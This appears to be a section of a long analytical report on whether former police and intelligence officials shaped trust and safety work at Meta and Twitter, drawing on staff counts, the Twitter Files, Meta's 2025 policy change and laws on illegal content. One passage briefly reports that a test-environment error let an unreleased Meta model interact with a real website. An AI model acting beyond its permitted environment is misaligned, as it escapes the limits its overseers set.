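Eisenstat had been a CIA officer before she joined Facebook, which counts against the view that the staff's backgrounds decided the outcome. Her plan should have done better if former officials could set priorities, and she would have been unlikely to propose it if intelligence work fixed a person's attention on foreign enemies. Stamos and Fishman helped build the surviving programme, though neither had been a police officer or prosecutor.

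A law enforcement background did help with one job, dealing with law enforcement. Fishman said that the lawyers who did this included people from the FBI, and that before 6 January he checked with them mostly out of duty. But Facebook's history doesn't show what would have happened if former prosecutors had run the ranking research and data scientists had pursued the propagandists. The closest cases are one or two people like Eisenstat.

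The two programmes differ more clearly in cost. In 2026 Meta removed a network of 1,263 accounts and pages that it traced to Israel and that had spent about $100 on advertisements. Another network, based in France and Spain, had spent about $21,400. Meta's net income in 2020 was $29 billion, so it could remove operations like these every day without a loss that investors would notice. A change to the ranking system, however, alters what billions of people see and how long they stay. Fighting scams can also cost Meta more, because scammers buy advertisements too. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Cost therefore explains the tolerance for hunting propagandists better than it explains the work on scams.

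Takedowns are also easy to count. A manager can report that 32 accounts were removed, but measuring how much anger a ranking change prevented takes an experiment. Counting removals does not show what they achieved, and Fishman admitted that his team never did a great job of measuring the effect of banning each group. Meta wrote in its August 2026 report that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, went quiet for more than a month early in 2026 and then returned with advertisements aimed at Hungary's election. Persistent threats like this give a company a good reason to keep its threat intelligence team.

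Politics also made it easier to act against hostile actors than to change the ranking system. Few in Congress would defend a Russian contractor, but a rule on political advertisements or a change to the ranking of news affects American politicians, who have allies there. The rule on inauthentic behaviour let Facebook act on elections without taking sides on what anybody said, while much of what Civic Integrity wanted would have looked partisan, regardless of the research behind it.

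Fishman offered a more ordinary explanation, which he called hearsay. By his account, Civic Integrity wanted to go further in changing the recommendation systems, and other teams found it uncooperative. It had its own engineers, so it had little need to win others' support. That may well be true, but in September 2022 Meta also cut a separate team that considered the downsides of its products (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*), and it is hard to explain both decisions by one team's behavior. Workers elsewhere describe similar problems. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), which drew on workshops with 33 content moderation professionals from industry and civil society, traces safety failures to the pursuit of growth and chronic underinvestment. The participants chose to attend and are not a representative sample, but hiring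 from the police does not seem to have been their main complaint.

The threat to growth and the political risk of each team's work explain most of what happened. These two factors would have protected the hunt for hostile actors and endangered the ranking research no matter who was on the teams.

### The change of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's automated filters, which had scanned for any breach of the rules, would now focus on "illegal and high-severity violations", such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud (transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). The company would act on lesser breaches only after a user reported them. He also dropped restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, and replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users.

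Zuckerberg's reasons had nothing to do with policing, though a former prosecutor might have made the same choice. He said that the filters' mistakes accounted for most of the censorship on Meta's platforms and that its rules were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". FIRE, a free-speech group, noted with approval that the changes closely followed its own recommendations. Zuckerberg also faced political pressure. MediaPost's *Meta* (2024) quotes a book in which Trump accused him of steering Facebook against him in 2020 and threatened him with life in prison if he did "anything illegal this time". Trump was president-elect when Zuckerberg announced the changes. Outsiders cannot know how much weight Zuckerberg gave to principle and how much to the threat.

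The change also shows how a company can start to look more like a police force without doing more policing. If a company stops filtering for bullying, crime makes up a larger share of what it filters for, even if the number of investigators stays the same. Bullying did lose priority here, as the last step of the claim about former officials requires, but the chief executive made that decision.

The results are hard to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved while violating content stayed about as rare as before in most areas. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, objected that Meta had changed the definition of a violation at the same time. Hateful posts that the rules now allow can stay on the site but no longer count as violations. Later in 2025 Meta recorded more violent and graphic content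 on Facebook, which it at first attributed to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the third quarter bullying on Facebook had also risen, and Meta now pointed mainly to changes in how its reviewers labelled the samples.

Outside critics gave larger numbers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that up to 97 per cent of enforcement in areas such as hate speech and incitement could stop. That looks like a worst case, since users still report content. In June 2026 the group found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). The group had opposed the change from the beginning, so an independent replication would be useful, though a fourfold rise would be hard to explain by bias alone.

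Reports this year have also cast doubt on Meta's promise of fewer mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting accounts in error and that AI often handled the appeals too. In the autumn, Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, notes that the company is still extending automation. These individual cases reveal little about the overall error rate, but they do show that Meta's automated systems have restricted political actors despite the focus on serious crime.

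Meta's work with the police has grown more visible over the same period. The first of its two threat reports for 2026 had chapters on drug cartels and on apps that make fake nude images. The second described a joint operation with the US Justice Department and the Royal Thai Police against scam networks, in which Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other items and supplied intelligence that contributed to 63 arrests. In October, Meta and 14 other companies joined police from ten countries against scammers in West Africa, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026). In December, Meta (2026) announced that work with law enforcement had helped it remove over 1.8 million accounts in three months for suspected sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images.

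Meta's threat reports now cover both hostile actors' use of AI and its use in stopping them. In the August 2026 edition, Meta says that the AI chapter focuses on "adversarial use" rather than unintended behaviour, but it includes one exception. A mistake in an outside firm's test environment had let an unreleased Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, interact with a real website. Anyone who read only the threat reports would have learned of this incident from an aside, though it is reasonable to leave such incidents out of a threat report, and Meta publishes separate safety reports when it releases its most advanced models.

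## Twitter and the counts of former officials

Critics who think former officials have too much influence at technology companies usually begin by counting them. MintPress News published several such articles in 2022, including MacLeod's on Facebook. The following spring, the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, counted 248 former officials across several large companies. These counts don't show what the former officials decided at the companies. Twitter, now called X, is unusual because outsiders can also examine one of those decisions. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, he let a few writers he chose search its internal messages. The results, known as the Twitter Files, show a former FBI lawyer giving advice about a disputed news story.

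### How journalists made the counts

MacLeod (2022) found former officials at Facebook through career profiles but gave no total. *The Federal Bureau of Tweets*, also by MacLeod, used similar sources and reported that Twitter had hired dozens of people from "the national security state". It identified 17 of them, of whom 12 had worked for the FBI or the CIA. The other five had ties to NATO, the British Army or the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington.

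Eleven of the 17 had been at the FBI. Judging by their job titles, five of those eleven worked in corporate security, four worked in policy or trust and safety, which was the work MacLeod was worried about, and one was a lawyer. The other worked in "global risk intelligence", which could mean several things. MacLeod's Facebook article also covers a mix of jobs, listing trust and safety managers alongside a recruiter, three people in communications and a former Secret Service agent who was reportedly responsible for Mark Zuckerberg's personal safety.

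The figure of 248 comes from the Daily Caller article "Hundreds Of Former Feds Have Flocked To Jobs In Big Tech". According to The Blaze's *Social media and big tech companies have hired hundreds from federal agencies*, it covers people who had worked for the CIA, the FBI, the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Google had 130 of them, Meta 47 and TikTok 25, which leaves 46 for Twitter and any other company in the search. Much of the hiring happened between 2017 and 2022. A companion Daily Caller article on Twitter relied on a LinkedIn search, and the count of 248 probably did too.

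This kind of search can miss people because nobody has to list a former employer on LinkedIn. It also can't be repeated once the people it found change or delete their profiles in response to the publicity. In a 2025 follow-up article, MacLeod reported that seven people he had named had since deleted their accounts and an eighth had removed NATO from his profile. He took this as concealment, though he conceded that people delete accounts for many reasons. Being called a spy in a widely shared article is one obvious reason to do so.

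The same search can also turn up people whose old jobs had little to do with crime, since the Justice Department employs competition lawyers as well as prosecutors. The Daily Signal reported a count by the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative group, of about 360 former Justice Department employees whom large technology companies had hired since 2000. That is more than the Daily Caller found for four agencies combined, so the count evidently depends heavily on which companies and years are included. The Daily Caller also mislabels James Baker, Twitter's deputy general counsel, as a "former FBI agent". He had been the bureau's general counsel, its chief lawyer, and had never worked cases as an agent.

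Neither MacLeod nor the Daily Caller compared the platforms with companies in other industries. The Intercept (2021) comes closer in an article on Amazon. It used LinkedIn to find at least 26 former FBI employees at the company, some of them in software development and human resources. It also notes that financial firms, casinos and oil companies have long hired from the bureau, and that Walmart reportedly put a former FBI officer in charge of a system for tracking its workers' activities and sympathies. Without a count from another industry, such as one at a large bank, it is unclear whether the figure of 47 at Meta is high, low or ordinary for a company of its size.

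Amazon began hiring more former law enforcement staff in 2019, during the period when the Daily Caller found most of the hires it counted. Amazon was staffing a security centre in Arizona, so Russian propaganda probably doesn't explain the increase. At least two of the former FBI agents it hired appear to have monitored union organising. This is a serious complaint about how companies use former agents, but it resembles the eBay harassment case more than the moderation of posts.

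The outlets that counted former officials at technology firms all had grievances against those firms. MintPress, a left-wing outlet hostile to American foreign policy, says it lost more than 90 per cent of its traffic from Google and over 99 per cent from Facebook. The conservative outlets believed Twitter had suppressed stories damaging to Democrats. Their politics do not make the job titles wrong, and the two camps produced similar lists despite their opposite complaints. Their slant is clearer in their conclusions. MacLeod, for example, wrote that it was almost becoming harder to find people in Meta's trust and safety work who had not been "agents of the state" than people who had.

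### What share of the staff they were

That claim can be checked roughly against Meta's own figure, cited by Blackwell, of 40,000 people working on safety and security. If all 47 former officials in the Daily Caller's tally were among them, they would make up about 0.12 per cent. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten, and the true number was 470, the share would be only 1.2 per cent.

The comparison is crude. The 47 could work anywhere in the company, while the 40,000 probably include many outsourced reviewers, who apply rules that other people write. A smaller denominator is more favourable to MacLeod. Facebook's Civic Integrity team had roughly 300 people, but even if all 47 had worked on a team that size, they would have made up only about 16 per cent of it.

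Twitter was smaller, so each person made up a larger share of the staff. Yoel Roth, its former head of trust and safety, told an audience of fact-checkers that he had led 220 people, according to Poynter (2023). He added that estimates of the trust and safety staff could range from 200 to several thousand, depending on whether they included engineers and contractors. MacLeod's Twitter article lists five former FBI or CIA employees in policy or trust and safety jobs. Five out of 220 is a little over 2 per cent. The count of five is a minimum, because MacLeod may have missed some, and not all five necessarily worked under Roth.

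Interviewing staff should be better than searching their profiles. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024 for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. Most had been managers or directors. Two mentioned earlier work in law enforcement or national security, and five mentioned work in civil society, such as charities and campaign groups. One had been an academic and one had worked in government. Twenty-seven also volunteered what they had studied. Political science was the most common subject, followed by social work or psychology, and criminology was not among the categories.

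Two of the 47 interviewees, or 4 per cent, were recorded as former officials, which is weaker evidence than it seems that such people are rare even among managers. Shulruff and Menking asked how people had come to the field but did not specifically ask where they had worked before. Their table records only nine answers on the point, and two of nine is 22 per cent. People who left the CIA for a social network may also be less likely to mention their old job than people who left a children's charity, particularly after MacLeod's articles. The interviewees came through industry events and personal recommendations, so whole circles of colleagues could be missing. Asking about previous employers in the next round of interviews would resolve most of this uncertainty.

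The interviews are more useful for understanding how these people see their work. By far the most common motive was to protect users. One interviewee said this could mean protecting them from other people, themselves, the company or the government, which covers far more than criminals and hostile states. But people who agree to discuss their profession with sympathetic researchers may describe it favorably. Drawing on 64 interviews, Denyer Willis concluded in a 2023 study that trust and safety staff were mainly concerned with protecting their companies.

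That study, *'Trust and safety'*, starts from the observation that the internet has no dominant provider of security, so companies that want people to trade and talk online have had to build their own protection. If this is right, a large platform will develop something like a police force because nobody else will police it, even if no police officer ever applies for a job there. Platforms would then be selecting former officers to fill a need they already had. Elizabeth Murray, the retired intelligence officer who was MacLeod's own source on the CIA, gave a similar reason for the hiring. She said that recruits arrive with expensive training, and often a security clearance, that taxpayers have already paid for.

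### A few people in senior posts

MacLeod's argument could hold even if former officials are a small percentage of staff. He maintains that they hold decision-making posts and share Washington's outlook, so the government does not need to tell the companies what to do. His examples include a former Marine Corps intelligence officer who became Facebook's vice president of trust and safety, and a former FBI intelligence manager who became Twitter's senior director of product trust. Another Twitter manager, who had worked for both the CIA and the FBI, handled its "highest-profile trust and safety escalations". The argument is reasonable, since one vice president can overrule a thousand reviewers.

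If the reply is correct, the companies' actions should reflect the outlook of these senior people. MacLeod thinks Twitter's reports on state propaganda do. By his count, they dealt with Russia seven times, Iran five times and China four times, which he calls close to a hit list of American adversaries. But the reports also dealt with Saudi Arabia, an American partner, four times and Egypt twice, as well as the United Arab Emirates and two NATO members, Spain and Turkey, so any staff who wanted to spare Washington's friends often failed to do so.

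The United States is also missing from the list, and that is harder to dismiss. Former officials may have been reluctant to look for American operations. But the FBI was also sending Twitter leads on foreign propaganda, and it had no reason to send any on propaganda from its own government. A team with no former officials would have produced a list with the same gap if it had depended on those leads.

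The Twitter Files offer some evidence that the former agents thought of themselves as a group. Hemingway (2022), in *Are FBI And CIA Agents ‘Sheep Dipped’ at Twitter*, quotes the writer Michael Shellenberger, who found that by 2020 the "Bu alumni" had a private channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and a crib sheet for newcomers from the bureau. Abbott's theory that occupations compete to define problems gives a reason to look for something like this. But a dozen people can keep a chat channel going, and Hemingway counted 14 former FBI and CIA employees at Twitter in December 2022. The channel's messages would be far better evidence than its existence. They would support MacLeod if they showed former agents agreeing on how Twitter should treat a propaganda campaign, but not if they only contained advice on matters such as pensions.

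Senior jobs at Twitter also carried less authority than their titles suggest. Roth, who had come to the company from graduate school, thought it should ban Donald Trump on 6 January 2021, the day of the Capitol riot. His superiors overruled him, and Twitter instead made Trump delete three posts, then banned him two days later. Roth could not get the money for a fact-checking programme like Facebook's either. A former intelligence officer in his job would have had the same superiors and budget.

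Musk's takeover showed that a senior post gave little protection. The Daily Caller found that 28 former officials left around that time, but that figure is hard to interpret because Musk laid off half of the company in November. It also found nine former FBI employees still there in the spring of 2023, including a senior director of trust and safety. Roth said that only one member of his core team of policy staff and investigators remained, and he described what was left of the trust and safety programme as "nonexistent". He had fallen out with Musk by then and had reason to be harsh. But if a few well-placed former agents had been setting Twitter's priorities, more of those priorities would probably have survived the change of owner.

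### The New York Post story

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. The story said he had introduced a Ukrainian businessman to his father. Twitter blocked users from sharing the story, then lifted the block about a day later. The block has since become the standard example of former officials at work inside a platform, mainly because of Baker, who had spent four years at the FBI before he became a lawyer at Twitter.

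Roth, not Baker, wrote the rule that Twitter applied. He had no police or intelligence career, and he wrote the rule, which was aimed at hostile states, in response to a public shock. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign and leaked them through social media accounts and WikiLeaks. No large platform acted, and Roth told the fact-checkers that the industry "completely screwed that one up". Under the policy on hacked materials that he then wrote, Twitter would remove material from the site if it had come from a hack and someone was leaking it.

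By Roth's account, the Post story met half of the test. Somebody was clearly leaking the emails, but he did not think there was enough evidence that they had been hacked. The known facts were odd. A computer repairman said he had acquired the laptop through his shop, and its contents had reached Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer. Outside security experts were speculating that this was another Russian operation. Roth recommended that Twitter do nothing, but his boss overruled him.

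In messages that the journalist Matt Taibbi published from the Twitter Files in December 2022, Baker's colleagues asked whether the policy justified the restriction. Baker replied that the company needed more facts to know whether the material was hacked, but that it was reasonable to assume for the moment that it might have been, and that caution was warranted. The former FBI lawyer therefore supported restricting the story, although the policy's author, who had no such background, had recommended leaving it alone.

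That is what imprinting would predict. Baker was the FBI's general counsel when Russia stole the emails in 2016, so it is plausible that a second theft seemed likelier to him than to most lawyers. But he was also a company lawyer facing a possible crime three weeks before an election, and a lawyer who had spent a career on mergers might have written the same message. A cautious lawyer could also have advised against blocking a large newspaper, since that carried considerable risk. One former official and one academic on opposite sides are too few to separate the effect of a career from the effect of temperament.

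Baker advised on this decision. Roth has consistently said that his own boss made it, and the published messages contain no order from Baker. Baker's position may have given his advice more weight than one lawyer's normally would, because trust and safety at Twitter reported to the chief legal officer, and Baker was deputy general counsel and a vice president in the same part of the company. MacLeod is right that a count of former officials would miss this. But a reporting line through the legal department gives influence to lawyers of every background.

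Baker and Roth testified before the House Oversight Committee in February 2023. Baker said he knew of no direction from any government agency over the story, and no unlawful collusion with one. Roth called the restriction a mistake. He said that Twitter had wanted to avoid repeating the errors of 2016, and that it was not obvious how to respond to a "suspected but not confirmed cyberattack" by a foreign government. Both men had reputations to defend. The writers who selected the messages had been invited by Musk, who wanted to discredit the previous management and had dismissed Baker two months before the hearing. Even so, the messages and the testimony both indicate that people at Twitter argued about the policy and that some of them were thinking about the 2016 election.

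At most, the episode could show that a former official's outlook influenced a decision. It doesn't bear on whether a focus on criminals and hostile states crowds out other work, because Twitter was deciding whether to restrict a newspaper story, and people on both sides were worried about a foreign operation. Evidence for the larger claim would be Baker, or someone like him, arguing that Twitter should spend its money on hunting propagandists instead of, for example, changing the design features that help harassment spread.

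Roth regards harassment as the "original sin" of social media. He wants companies to fight organised harassment with the methods they developed against state propaganda. Like Fishman at Facebook, Roth has an investigator's outlook, and he did not learn it in the FBI.

### Requests from serving officials

Much of the anger about former agents at Twitter concerns people who were still in government at the time. In a sworn statement in December 2020, Roth said that federal agencies had told him in regular meetings that they expected hack-and-leak operations shortly before the election. This warning probably made the Post story look more suspicious, and Twitter would have received it even if the company had never hired anybody from the bureau.

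Twitter was open about some of these contacts. In September 2020 it thanked the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force for its collaboration. A month later it announced that it had used FBI intelligence to remove about 130 accounts that appeared to come from Iran and were trying to disrupt discussion of a presidential debate. MacLeod notes that the four posts Twitter released as examples had received no likes or retweets, which suggests that the operation had little effect. If so, the FBI influenced what Twitter worked on by supplying an easy case, and no former official needed to be involved.

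Former agents may still make such contacts easier. Coleen Rowley, a former FBI agent who became a whistleblower, told MacLeod that retired agents can call an old friend at the bureau to "find out stuff", including whether an investigation is under way, so that information passes from the government to the company. She also thought that agents who hope for a well-paid job in technology may go easy on the companies while still at the bureau. This is almost the reverse of MacLeod's worry, because the platforms would be influencing the FBI. Both kinds of influence could exist, but it is impossible to tell from a list of LinkedIn profiles which is stronger.

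Weingarten (2023), another critic, told a House committee that senior officials and members of Congress had pressed companies to police speech more aggressively, at times by threatening new regulation or legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee later concluded that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had violated the First Amendment by pressing companies to act against lawful speech. A threat of regulation puts pressure on executives whatever their previous careers, so these accusations, if true, weaken the case that executives' backgrounds explain what the platforms did.

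In Murthy v. Missouri, two states and five social media users sued federal officials, arguing that the officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and elections. In June 2024 the Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three, that none of them had standing to seek an order against the officials, so it did not rule on the merits. They needed to show that a platform was likely to restrict their posts in future because of the officials' actions, and the majority found the link too weak. It observed that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgement.

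The court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, so neither the government's defenders nor its critics can cite the case as a finding that the contacts were lawful or amounted to censorship. The three dissenting justices thought one of the users had shown enough for the court to decide the question, and they would have sided with her.

The case was not about former officials either, and a lawsuit about them would face a more basic obstacle, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. A lawyer who has left the FBI for a private company no longer works for the government, and can advise the company to take down a story without raising a constitutional question, unless someone can show that the government was behind the advice.

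## Law and professional standards as other sources of the emphasis on crime

A company that had never hired a former police officer, prosecutor or intelligence analyst would still have to deal with crime, because the law requires it to. In the United States, for example, it must report any child sexual abuse material it finds on its service. Its safety staff would also belong to a profession with its own list of abuses and advice on working with the police. If these laws and standards account for most of companies' focus on crime, staff backgrounds matter much less than critics of Facebook and Twitter supposed.

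Law has influenced the field from early on. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) writes in its history that companies set up many of their teams partly to comply with early internet legislation, which helps explain why some teams grew out of legal departments and remain close to them. In a discussion transcribed by Jackson (2025) in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, the law professor Danielle Citron recalls that Twitter's public rules at first amounted to a ban on copyright violations, spam, impersonation and child sexual abuse material. American law gave Twitter duties on two of these, copyright and child sexual abuse material. The rules did not mention stalking or harassment, although in 2009 Del Harvey, one of two people then handling abuse at Twitter, was seeing so much of it that she asked Citron for help.

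Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, added in the same discussion that companies had long employed advertising compliance teams. These teams kept guns out of British advertisements and prescription drugs out of European ones, though nobody called the work trust and safety.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

A federal statute requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that acts as the national clearing house, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to the police. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine.

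Complying with this duty takes a good deal of staff and software. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* that the same several hundred thousand images have historically circulated repeatedly. Companies therefore compare uploads with a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known images. When the software finds a match, someone has to assemble a report. NCMEC encourages companies to include the files and information about the apparent offender and victim, so that investigators can find both people.

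The police then send requests of their own, which TSPA's *Law Enforcement Response* describes. An agency can tell a company to keep a copy of an account's records for 90 days while the agency prepares its legal papers. It can obtain the user's name, address and means of payment with a subpoena. It generally needs a search warrant to read private messages, and a judge will sign one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Company staff have to check the officer's badge number, work email address and signature, because impostors sometimes send fake requests. A company that ignores a valid subpoena or warrant can be fined.

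The company therefore needs engineers to run the matching software, reviewers to check what it finds, lawyers to read the warrants and someone who can talk to detectives. This work also produces figures the company can publish. NCMEC received over 20 million reports in 2024, according to Kelley and colleagues, and large platforms regularly publish how many requests they receive from governments. These figures are a poor measure of crime. For example, a single viral meme caused NCMEC's first day with a million reports, in 2023.

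The legal duty may also explain some of the hiring. A company that receives hundreds of warrants has a good reason to employ someone who used to write them. If a researcher found many former officers and a lot of crime-fighting at the same company, the law might have caused both.

But American law does not require companies to search for this material, only to report it once they know about it. A service that never scanned its users' pictures would have little to report, so most of the 20 million reports presumably began with a search that a company chose to make. Companies must have reasons other than the statute for searching, such as disgust, fear of bad publicity, pressure from politicians or the advice of a former prosecutor.

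### Illegal content in Britain and systemic risk in Europe

Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, covers far more crimes. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces it, sorts over 130 priority offences into 17 kinds of illegal harm, including terrorism, fraud, modern slavery, foreign interference and, most recently, animal cruelty. *Online Safety Act illegal and harmful content*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also lists stalking, threats to kill and assisting unlawful immigration. Services must assess how likely these harms are and how serious they would be.

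The Act's influence is easy to see at PURE, a dating app. PURE's *Priority Illegal Content and Online Safety page* explains how the company handles the types of illegal content that the Act covers, and declares zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, terrorism and human trafficking. Terrorism is probably not the main worry of people who use a dating app. A statute can lead a company to adopt a prosecutor's priorities even if nobody with that background works there.

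In Britain, Ofcom tells companies to consider how their service's design, functions and user base affect the risk, so an assessor might ask whether strangers can send messages to children. This is close to situational crime prevention, but under these duties the assessor is still asking which crimes a feature makes easier. A feature that keeps adults scrolling late into the night involves no offence, so these duties do not cover it. Separate duties in the Act protect children from some content that is legal but harmful, such as posts that encourage self-harm.

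The EU's Digital Services Act is broader. Online services must let people report illegal content, and hosting services must tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess "systemic risks". According to King & Spalding's *The Global Content Regulation Landscape*, these include harm to fundamental rights, disinformation and electoral manipulation as well as illegal content. The platforms must then reduce these risks, by changing their algorithms if necessary, and undergo independent audits every year. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

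If law determines what companies work on, the Digital Services Act should have increased work on structural risk. Facebook's Civic Integrity team studied questions much like those the Act now raises, but Facebook broke up the team before the Act existed, when no law required the work. If Meta has revived that research since the Act took effect, that would be good evidence that law has this effect. Meta's public reports on its risk assessments would not be enough to establish a revival, and would need to be checked against budgets and staff numbers.

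Such a revival may not happen. Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar writing in Lawfare, argues that the Act has brought a "state-imposed mania for quantification". Auditors from firms such as Deloitte need something to check, and they can count the posts a company removed more easily than they can judge whether it struck the right balance between free expression and human dignity. Keller's argument is about incentives, which she does not measure. Still, a law that covers structural risk could reward the kind of work that investigators already do.

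### How much time goes on crime

The emphasis on crime may also be weaker than the critics assume. For *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a report that Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) commissioned from Deloitte, researchers interviewed 26 trust and safety leaders at companies covered by the Online Safety Act. The leaders rated how much time their teams spent on each of five categories of work, from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it).

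"Quality of experience", which covers routine content moderation, appeals and spam, came first with an average of 3.97. Platform safety, which includes helping users in danger, scored 3.53. Identity and behaviour, which includes threat intelligence and investigations of abusive users, scored 2.93. Data, compliance and privacy, where the researchers placed responses to the police, scored 2.80. Fraud came last at 2.33.

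The low score for fraud is misleading, since 58 per cent of the leaders said a separate or parallel team handled it. DSIT explains that fraud work often requires experience in financial crime and with law enforcement, so some former officers probably work outside trust and safety. The categories also overlap, so a moderator who removes a terrorist video could be counted under more than one. The interviews took place before the Act's illegal-content duties came into force in March 2025. Repeating the survey now would show whether police work and compliance have moved up the ranking.

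### The profession's list of abuses

Companies also forbid things that the law does not require them to forbid, and the profession has its own list. In *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards*, Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) compared TSPA's schema of content abuse with the published community guidelines of 12 livestreaming platforms. They found substantial agreement, most of all at Twitch and YouTube. The schema was a much poorer fit for the Korean service AfreecaTV and for adult camming sites, where performers broadcast sexual content. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that the profession has a narrow idea of which companies belong to its industry.

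People from large American companies helped build the profession and may have based its schema on rules they already had, so the agreement does not show that the schema influenced the platforms. Comparing the dates of older versions of each platform's guidelines with the date of the schema would help establish which came first.

*Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a set of teaching slides by François, Olaizola Rosenblat and Soeth, presents what appears to be the same schema. The first of its seven groups is "Violent & Criminal Behavior", which includes extremist groups, threats, child abuse, sexual exploitation and trafficking. The other six cover regulated goods such as drugs and weapons, offensive content, user safety, spam and other mass abuse, fraud, and rules specific to one community. The schema fits camming sites poorly, probably in part because it treats commercial sexual activity,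 which is their whole business, as a kind of abuse.

Roughly half of the 24 entries in TSPA's list of abuse types describe things that are crimes in many countries. The rest include nudity, graphic violence, misinformation and off-topic posts, which police would usually have no reason to pursue. But all 24 describe things users do. None covers a ranking system that rewards anger, a companion app that guilts people into staying, or a commission that gives a marketplace a share of the proceeds from shill bidding. The omission is understandable because a moderator needs a list of what users may not post, but it becomes a problem if a company treats the list as a complete account of harm. Stanford's *Reading Syllabus* assigns the list for the first day of its 2026 course, so students there learn it early.

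Researchers describe the field in similar terms. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, describe a continuing contest between "attackers" and "defenders", and they count law enforcement among the defenders. They ran workshops with 43 experts on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism, which earlier literature had named as top priorities. Harassment and false claims about elections are often legal, but all five subjects involve an attacker. People can therefore learn from the field's own literature to look for hostile actors.

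The profession's reading covers crime less than its list might suggest. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Library* has 22 items on harassment and 19 on hate speech, but only seven on child exploitation, three on violence and criminal behaviour, and none on law enforcement response. These numbers partly reflect the topics academics prefer to write about.

### The association's advice on working with the police

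The curriculum in TSPA's *Trust & Safety Curriculum Overview* has a chapter on law enforcement. TSPA advises companies to get to know the police before a crisis, so that they already know whom to call if, for example, a child is abducted. It recommends that companies and police share the names of threatening accounts and what they know about wider trends. It also says that helping to prevent harm is satisfying, and warns that staff without such partnerships "may feel powerless".

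Much of the chapter is about how trust and safety work differs from policing, although a critic could read it as an invitation to behave like detectives. TSPA reminds staff that they cannot arrest or question anyone, and that police may lawfully use fake accounts that break a platform's rules. It also says that American police are unlikely to act on hateful speech alone, so a company may do better to contact a group such as Life After Hate, which helps people leave extremist movements. Other recommendations include designing products to make harm less likely.

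Regular contact with the authorities can also lead to conflict. According to TSPA's guide to legal requests, Microsoft sued the American government in April 2016 over 2,576 secrecy demands it had received in 18 months, 68 per cent of which appeared to have no end date. The following year, the Justice Department issued guidelines limiting such demands.

The advice is least definite on law enforcement referral, when a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. TSPA's *Law Enforcement Referral* tells staff to weigh the severity of the threat and their legal obligations against privacy and civil liberties. It warns that a company that stays silent about a credible threat to someone's life may face legal trouble and lose public confidence. In its introduction to the subject, TSPA ranks threats to life above fraud and recommends written criteria and training to make these judgements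 less subjective.

Clear criteria should reduce the influence of a reviewer's background, as the 2020 reform seems to have done for New York judges. But a former prosecutor writing those criteria might set a lower threshold for calling the police than a former social worker would. TSPA's chapter lists six authors without describing their careers. If any of them were former law enforcement officials, the chapter's advice would be one way for police experience to influence companies that never hired an officer.

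### Protecting the company or its users

Denyer Willis gives a more sceptical account of why the profession exists. For *‘Trust and safety’*, he supplemented his interviews by observing a group that brought together staff from several companies. He borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of the city as both a market and a fortress, where merchants will trade inside the walls if somebody keeps order and decides who may come in. He argues that trust and safety staff do this work for the company online, by building trust between strangers and deciding "what belongs and what does not".

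If this explanation is right, a company has reason to exclude swindlers, because they frighten customers away, but much less reason to examine the market's own rules, because it profits from them. It would then neglect structural risk out of self-interest. The theory less easily explains why moderators remove popular and profitable content, unless the removal protects the company from something worse, such as a boycott by advertisers.

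Shulruff and Menking found, by contrast, that staff were mainly moved by a wish to protect users. Both findings can be true, because companies may fund the work for reasons other than those that motivate their staff. Allen said that employees at Facebook often warned about a problem for a year and got support only when it produced bad press. Citron similarly thought that companies began investing seriously in moderation from about 2014, after attacks on women in gaming and the theft of celebrities' nude photographs, largely because advertisers did not want to appear beside rape threats. Neither mentions police recruits as a reason for the increased support.

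### From safety work to compliance

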